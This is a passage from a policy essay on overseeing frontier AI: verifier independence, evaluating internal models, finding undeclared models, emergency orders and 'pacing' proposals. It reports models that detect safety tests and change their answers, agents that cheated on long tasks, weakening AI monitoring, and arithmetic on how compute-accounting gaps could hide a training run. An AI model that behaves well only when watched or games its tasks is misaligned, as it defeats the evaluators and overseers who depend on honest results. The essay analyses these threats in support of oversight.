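Under this bill, a company could no longer dismiss its evaluators because it disliked their questions. But it would still choose which licensed verifier to hire, so a verifier known for being strict might lose business. The bill's sponsors evidently see this risk, since they would have Congress's auditors report every year on the verifiers' independence. It would be safer for the government to assign verifiers and charge the companies for them.

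The duty would also apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, so a laboratory that sold nothing would be exempt from this rule too.

A licence also can't supply knowledge that nobody has. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies. Accountants have agreed rules for what counts as profit, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could mark true or false. She fears that safety standards can't develop if everyone must rely on a few people's private judgement. She thinks Anthropic's redactions do more damage than they would in a mature field, because other researchers need the evidence to work out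 how to do a good assessment.

### Models that suspect a test

An evaluator with complete access can still get misleading answers from a model. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can often detect when they are being tested, and they may then give the answers that evaluators hope for. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests in which a pre-release Claude model considered, in 96 per cent of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends).

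Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of a certain kind of task, but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 96 per cent of tests, it will misbehave in only 0.4 per cent of them, 25 times less often than in real work. An evaluator who ran 100 tests would have about a two-thirds chance of seeing nothing wrong.

An evaluator who sees only good behaviour can't easily tell whether a model would behave the same way if it didn't suspect a test. Even a model that does suspect one may behave exactly as it would have anyway, and a cautious model might reasonably have that suspicion about every strange request.

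A model's awareness that it is being tested weakens claims about what it can't or won't do much more than claims about what it can do. A model might hide its skill at finding software flaws, but it can't fake a working attack in front of a competent engineer. It can sometimes fake success on a badly designed task, however. METR found that agents had cheated in some long-task runs that at first looked successful, so evaluators have to check the work as well as the score.

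Evaluators can make their tests more realistic, since inconsistent data or oddly behaving tools may reveal that a task is a test. They can also study what a model does in ordinary work. This is a strong reason to place evaluators inside a company, where they can read records of real use, especially since no such records exist elsewhere for an internal-only model.

Companies often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and reasoning, but the AI Security Institute warns that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. Unless the methods improve, evaluators' reassurances about internal models may therefore be less reliable in a year than they are now.

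### Looking for a model that nobody declared

All of this assumes that the company has shown its evaluators the right model. The main ways to look for a model it hasn't shown them are examining its computing records, listening to its staff, and building checks into the chips.

An auditor can check a laboratory's computing records much as they would check a company's accounts. The auditor can ask what each group of chips did every day, and the hours spent on training, experiments, customers and internal use should add up to the total for all the laboratory's chips. If many hours are missing, or if staff are using far more computing than the declared models would explain, the auditor can ask why. Bills for electricity and rented data centres provide a partial check on the laboratory's own figures.

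A small percentage error in a very large company's account of its chips could hide the training of a very large model. Suppose that a laboratory has a million chips, that each does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second during training, and that the auditor can't account for 5 per cent of them. Those 50,000 chips could complete 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold for a frontier model in the state laws, in about 58 days. At a laboratory with 100,000 chips, the same 5 per cent error would leave only 5,000 chips, which would need about 19 months. The largest companies therefore need the most accurate accounts, but their accounts are also the most complicated.

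A company could also disguise a training run as a set of ordinary experiments, or improve a declared model with further training that uses much less computing power. Records can make a large hidden project harder to run and riskier to lie about, but they can't rule out a small one.

Staff know things that a laboratory's financial records don't show, and many people usually work on a leading model. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden model independently has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it within a year. The chance that at least one person reports it is then 98 per cent if 200 people know, but 10 per cent if only five do. OpenAI's prototype in the Hugging Face incident had only a few users, so early models may be the easiest to hide.

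The 2 per cent also depends on what happens to people who talk. In October news emerged that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. They had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face incident, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The researchers denied mishandling sensitive information and wrote that former colleagues had become "afraid to speak". They also accused the company of putting corporate interests above safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called their conduct a "significant breach of trust" and said it had not fired them for raising safety concerns.

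Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. But an employee who knew of an undeclared model and read the news that week would probably have been more hesitant to tell anyone outside the laboratory.

Embedded evaluators could make it easier for employees to report a hidden model, because they already have permission to hear the company's secrets. This won't work well at OpenAI yet. NPR reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That may be a reasonable way to control ordinary leaks, but employees are unlikely to report a hidden model if the company will be told first. Every employee should be able to speak privately with an evaluator, which would be little burden to a company with nothing to hide.

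Hardware-based verification would rely less on anyone's honesty. In one version, each chip would regularly record a fingerprint of the model it was working on, a short code calculated from the model's weights that doesn't reveal them. The company would later show an inspector which training run produced each fingerprint, and the inspector would repeat small, randomly chosen pieces of the run to see whether the results matched. Even if only 2 per cent of the pieces were false, an inspector who repeated 100 of them would have an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one false piece.

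Using records from a laboratory's chips to check its claims is still mostly a research idea. The chips would have to resist tampering by an owner who has them in the building and can hire excellent engineers. Repeating a calculation on different machines can give slightly different numbers, so inspectors would need to distinguish harmless variation from fraud. Millions of chips already in use were not designed for this, and inspectors could not check records from chips they didn't know about. It would be unwise to design a disclosure law for the next few years around this method.

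For now, a government could require a senior executive to regularly sign a statement that lists the company's most capable models and says that it has no stronger ones, with serious penalties if this is false. The signature wouldn't prove the statement true, but a company hiding a model would have to lie rather than stay silent, and computing records or a single employee could expose the lie. The executive would also have to ask the research teams what they have before signing.

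## Who could act on a disclosed gain, and how?

A laboratory's report that an unreleased model has made a dangerous gain in capability protects people only if someone acts on it. That person needs the authority to act, the skill to understand the report, and a plan. Before the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI's on-call staff saw an alarm about the hacking test but let the test continue. A standing rule to end the test after such an alarm might have helped more than another report.

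The US government is less equipped to act. CAISI, its centre for testing AI models, relies on companies to take part voluntarily, and Lau and colleagues report that its director, Chris Fall, left in July after three months in the job. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials directly. It also wants CAISI to write guidelines in advance for managing rapid gains in capability.

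### From a warning to a halt

The table lists the main responses from mildest to strongest.

| Response | Who could order it in December 2026 | Effect on an internal-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Warn defenders | Anyone who knows about the capability | None, but others can prepare |
| Delay release | The company, sometimes at the government's request | None |
| Move staff and computing power to safety work | The company | Slower progress on its successors |
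| Restrict internal use | The company | Less access, or less use in research |
| Halt training | The company | The model never reaches its full ability |

Issuing a warning requires no new legal powers. Warnings can also cross borders, since the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

Delaying a release protects people from misuse by customers. But a delay alone leaves the company's own staff free to use the model, so it widens the gap between internal and public AI. OpenAI restricted its launch of GPT-5.6 for roughly two weeks while CAISI tested the model further. A White House official later said that OpenAI had not needed permission to release it.

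Moving people is slower but affects the research itself. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving over 100 more, including several of its most senior capability leads. Outsiders can't tell how much this will slow the company down without knowing how many people remain on the capability teams.

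Restricting internal use is the first of these responses to directly limit what a finished model does inside the laboratory. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic has pushed back full internal deployment of one frontier model. It has also delayed pretraining its next model from November to at least January, to improve security. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said no incident had prompted this.

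A decision to halt or postpone training is the hardest to base on evidence, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. It has to rest on the behavior of earlier models, the quality of the company's security, and forecasts.

### Emergency orders and export controls

The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would also create national reporting rules, would let the government order the two strongest responses. According to Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. The Secretary would first have to find in writing that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a present or impending risk of a disaster on roughly the scale that the state laws call catastrophic.

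In urgent cases, the Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require the full written finding and expire after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. A provisional order followed by a final order could restrict a model for 135 days, which is longer than the 116 days between the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview and the deadline for the government's voluntary framework.

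Each order would have to state its basis and what would end it. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could also challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington and then appeal. Congress would receive every order. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, ten times the bill's penalty for failing to report, and wilful violations would be crimes.

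These orders could cover a laboratory that sells nothing, because they apply to any developer of a frontier model, whatever its revenue. But it would be exempt from the bill's requirement for internal-use summaries, so the Secretary might not know there was anything to restrict.

The required finding is also a poor fit for automated research. A model that doubles the speed of a laboratory's research doesn't injure anyone by doing so. The Secretary would have to argue that one of its successors might injure someone, and it is difficult to call that injury imminent.

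The Secretary could also choose not to act, since an independent verifier's report of an imminent catastrophic risk only requires the Secretary to consider an order. The current administration prefers voluntary measures. Six American companies signed an accord of voluntary safety commitments at the end of September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

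Yet in June the same administration had used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to turn both off for everyone. Fall joined the talks about restoring access, and the government lifted the controls around the end of the month.

The controls came quickly, but they applied to models that Anthropic had already announced. If officials had somehow heard about an equally dangerous internal-only model, barring foreigners from it would still have let the company's American staff keep using it.

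Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would have to explain the security concern, which Anthropic said June's letter didn't do. The Act would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That should prevent officials from improvising as they did in June, although they could presumably still use export controls if they gave a different reason.

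### Three versions of pacing

On 28 July 2026, employees of companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Lau and colleagues counted more than 1,100 signatures, and the Institute for Progress later counted over 1,300. The signers wanted governments to be able to gain time if AI became too powerful to manage safely, but they did not ask for a pause.

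The institute divides their case into three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would be dangerous, and being able to slow down is a good response. It finds the most evidence for the first. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, and in a simple forecast by METR, AI does over 99 per cent of research tasks by 2032. The other two claims rest more on qualitative arguments.

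It also calls "pacing" too vague and proposes a conditional version. Experts would identify the kinds of automated research likely to create severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power from that research to other work, which could include spreading existing AI more widely or research on safety and resilience. AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

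Gradualists could accept much of this, since wider use gives outsiders the experience that resilience depends on. But the institute doesn't say how far the government should steer the company's resources or how long officials would have to decide. An incentive might also be too weak to sway a company that thinks it is about to win the race.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September for slowing down, partly because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer as it helped to build its successors. His other reason was that the Hugging Face incident showed what badly aligned agents might do. He worried that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about these dangers, but that an extra year or two could now greatly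 reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan for legislation followed in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", but his proposals cover training and internal use as well as release. According to Parekh, companies near the frontier would have to assess risks whenever they begin training a model or using it internally. Government or licensed testers could block training as well as releases, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. Capability thresholds would stop the training or deployment of models whose safety had not kept up. In June, Anthropic had asked only for a power to block or reverse a model's release.

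The most novel part would slow the use of AI to build AI. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Its wait covers only models that advance the frontier and only research meant to make future models more capable, so safety and security staff can use a new model immediately. Anthropic decides which research counts, and some projects will serve both capability and safety purposes.

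Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Amodei's offer of a 14-day wait absurdly short. He had compared AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now says the offer amounts to slowing to 85 km/h. If six more generations of models remained before the edge, 14-day waits would add at most 84 days.

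The real delay would probably be shorter. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulate the waits using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126, so neither would provide the year or two that Amodei wants. The delays are this short because researchers keep working with the previous AI system, which is only slightly worse. The exact numbers depend on a speculative model, but this explanation is convincing.

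A wait before a company uses a new model in its capability research could still help defenders. A 60-day wait starting on 24 February would have kept Mythos Preview out of Anthropic's capability research until 25 April, 18 days after the public heard about the model. But defenders can't use the time unless the company tells someone outside that the wait has begun. A risk assessment at the start of internal use could provide that notice if somebody passed the important part on to defenders.

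### Would the leading companies benefit?

VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would be shaping regulation for its own benefit. Some supporters of regulation share this suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes rules but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is wrong to reject regulation but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

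The charge is weak against the waiting period. If the law copied Anthropic's version, it would restrict the leader most, because a company that is only catching up has no frontier-advancing model to hold back. The charge is stronger against safety tests and thresholds, which companies with large safety teams would meet most easily and would probably help write. The rules would be more credible if people with no stake in the companies wrote them. The new regulator that the Trump administration was considering in July, which would vet models with the industry's input, would have the same weakness.

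Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks wants to discipline AI companies through product liability rather than a system of approvals. In a CBS News interview, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks suggested that fears about AI were overblown and becoming "a panic".

Product liability fits internal-only models badly because they aren't products. A company such as Hugging Face might sue for negligence, but only after the harm and only if it could find out whose model was responsible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's reply that AI companies should face both liability and regulation, and that obeying the rules shouldn't protect them from lawsuits. This position seems right, and it counts against the charge of regulatory capture, since a company seeking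 a favourable law would normally want that protection.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry that licensing concentrates control and weakens resilience, and the same concern applies to these powers. An official who can stop any laboratory's work can also favour one company over another. In July more than 20 companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, similarly argued that restricting open-weight models would consolidate power among a few developers.

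This is a serious worry about permanent licences. It applies less to an order that covers one model, expires after 90 days and has to survive a hearing. A company with a secret lead has also already concentrated power, and outsiders have no hearing in which to challenge it. Anthropic's June proposal would limit the government to four kinds of risk and add protections against political favouritism. The Institute for Progress would judge any new measure partly by whether it disadvantages cautious companies or creates machinery that someone is likely to misuse. Both are sensible, but no wording can make an emergency power safe from officials who want to abuse it, so independent courts matter a great deal.

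### What if rivals don't slow down?

A company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That probably helps explain why Anthropic chose 14 days for itself while recommending 60 to 90 for everyone.

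A law that binds every American laboratory would largely solve this problem in the United States. An agreement among the companies would be harder, because some forms of coordination might break competition law. Members of Congress introduced a bill in July to settle how that law applies when companies share information about the risks of frontier models, but agreeing to slow down together is a much bigger step than sharing information.

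China is the harder case. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of it. If Gould and Bostock are right, a 60-day wait sets a company back about four months in total. Against a rival that didn't wait, this would reduce a six-month lead to two months and a 12-month lead to eight. The wait might therefore use up most of a small lead and still be too short to make AI much safer.

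Amodei replies, in Mowshowitz's summary, that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He wants tighter export controls on chips, and would try to coordinate with China while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. The Institute for Progress similarly wants to extend the American lead and discuss joint guidelines with China. Trying to hold China back makes coordination harder, because it gives China less reason to cooperate. Amodei's reply is convincing if the wait is short and the lead is a year, but much less so if there are repeated halts and the lead is six months.

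### When resilience becomes prevention

In the timing condition, V + R ≤ D, a warning to defenders shortens the visibility lag, V. Most of the stronger responses lengthen D, the time before a capability can do serious harm outside the laboratory. Lengthening D temporarily so that defenders can finish their work is still a resilience policy. It becomes prevention when the aim is to stop the capability from ever existing or spreading.

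One practical way to tell resilience from precaution is to ask what would end the restriction. If the government held back a hacking model until software makers had repaired the worst flaws, the restriction would help them prepare and recover. If the government held it back until the developer showed that the model was safe, the restriction would be precaution in Marchant and Stevens's sense, however long it lasted. Amodei's waiting period can be part of a resilience policy if defenders hear about the model, but his thresholds for blocking training can't.

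An emergency order that allowed 45 days to patch hospital computers would be resilience. But Rep. Trahan's office mentions no limit on how often the Secretary could renew a 90-day order, so a long series of renewals could amount to a ban.

A policy that waits for evidence can still be preventive. Anthropic says it first supported transparency laws because nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, and it hoped that evidence would later allow more precise laws. In June it decided the risks were clear enough to justify blocking dangerous releases. That proposal is preventive because it would keep a dangerous model from spreading.

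Resilience theorists don't rule out delay. Wildavsky made an exception for predictable dangers, and Marchant and Stevens made one for irreversible dangers. A delay of a few months may give defenders enough time to prepare for a hacking model. Defences against new pathogens take much longer to build, so a long enough delay for a model that helps people design them would be almost a ban.
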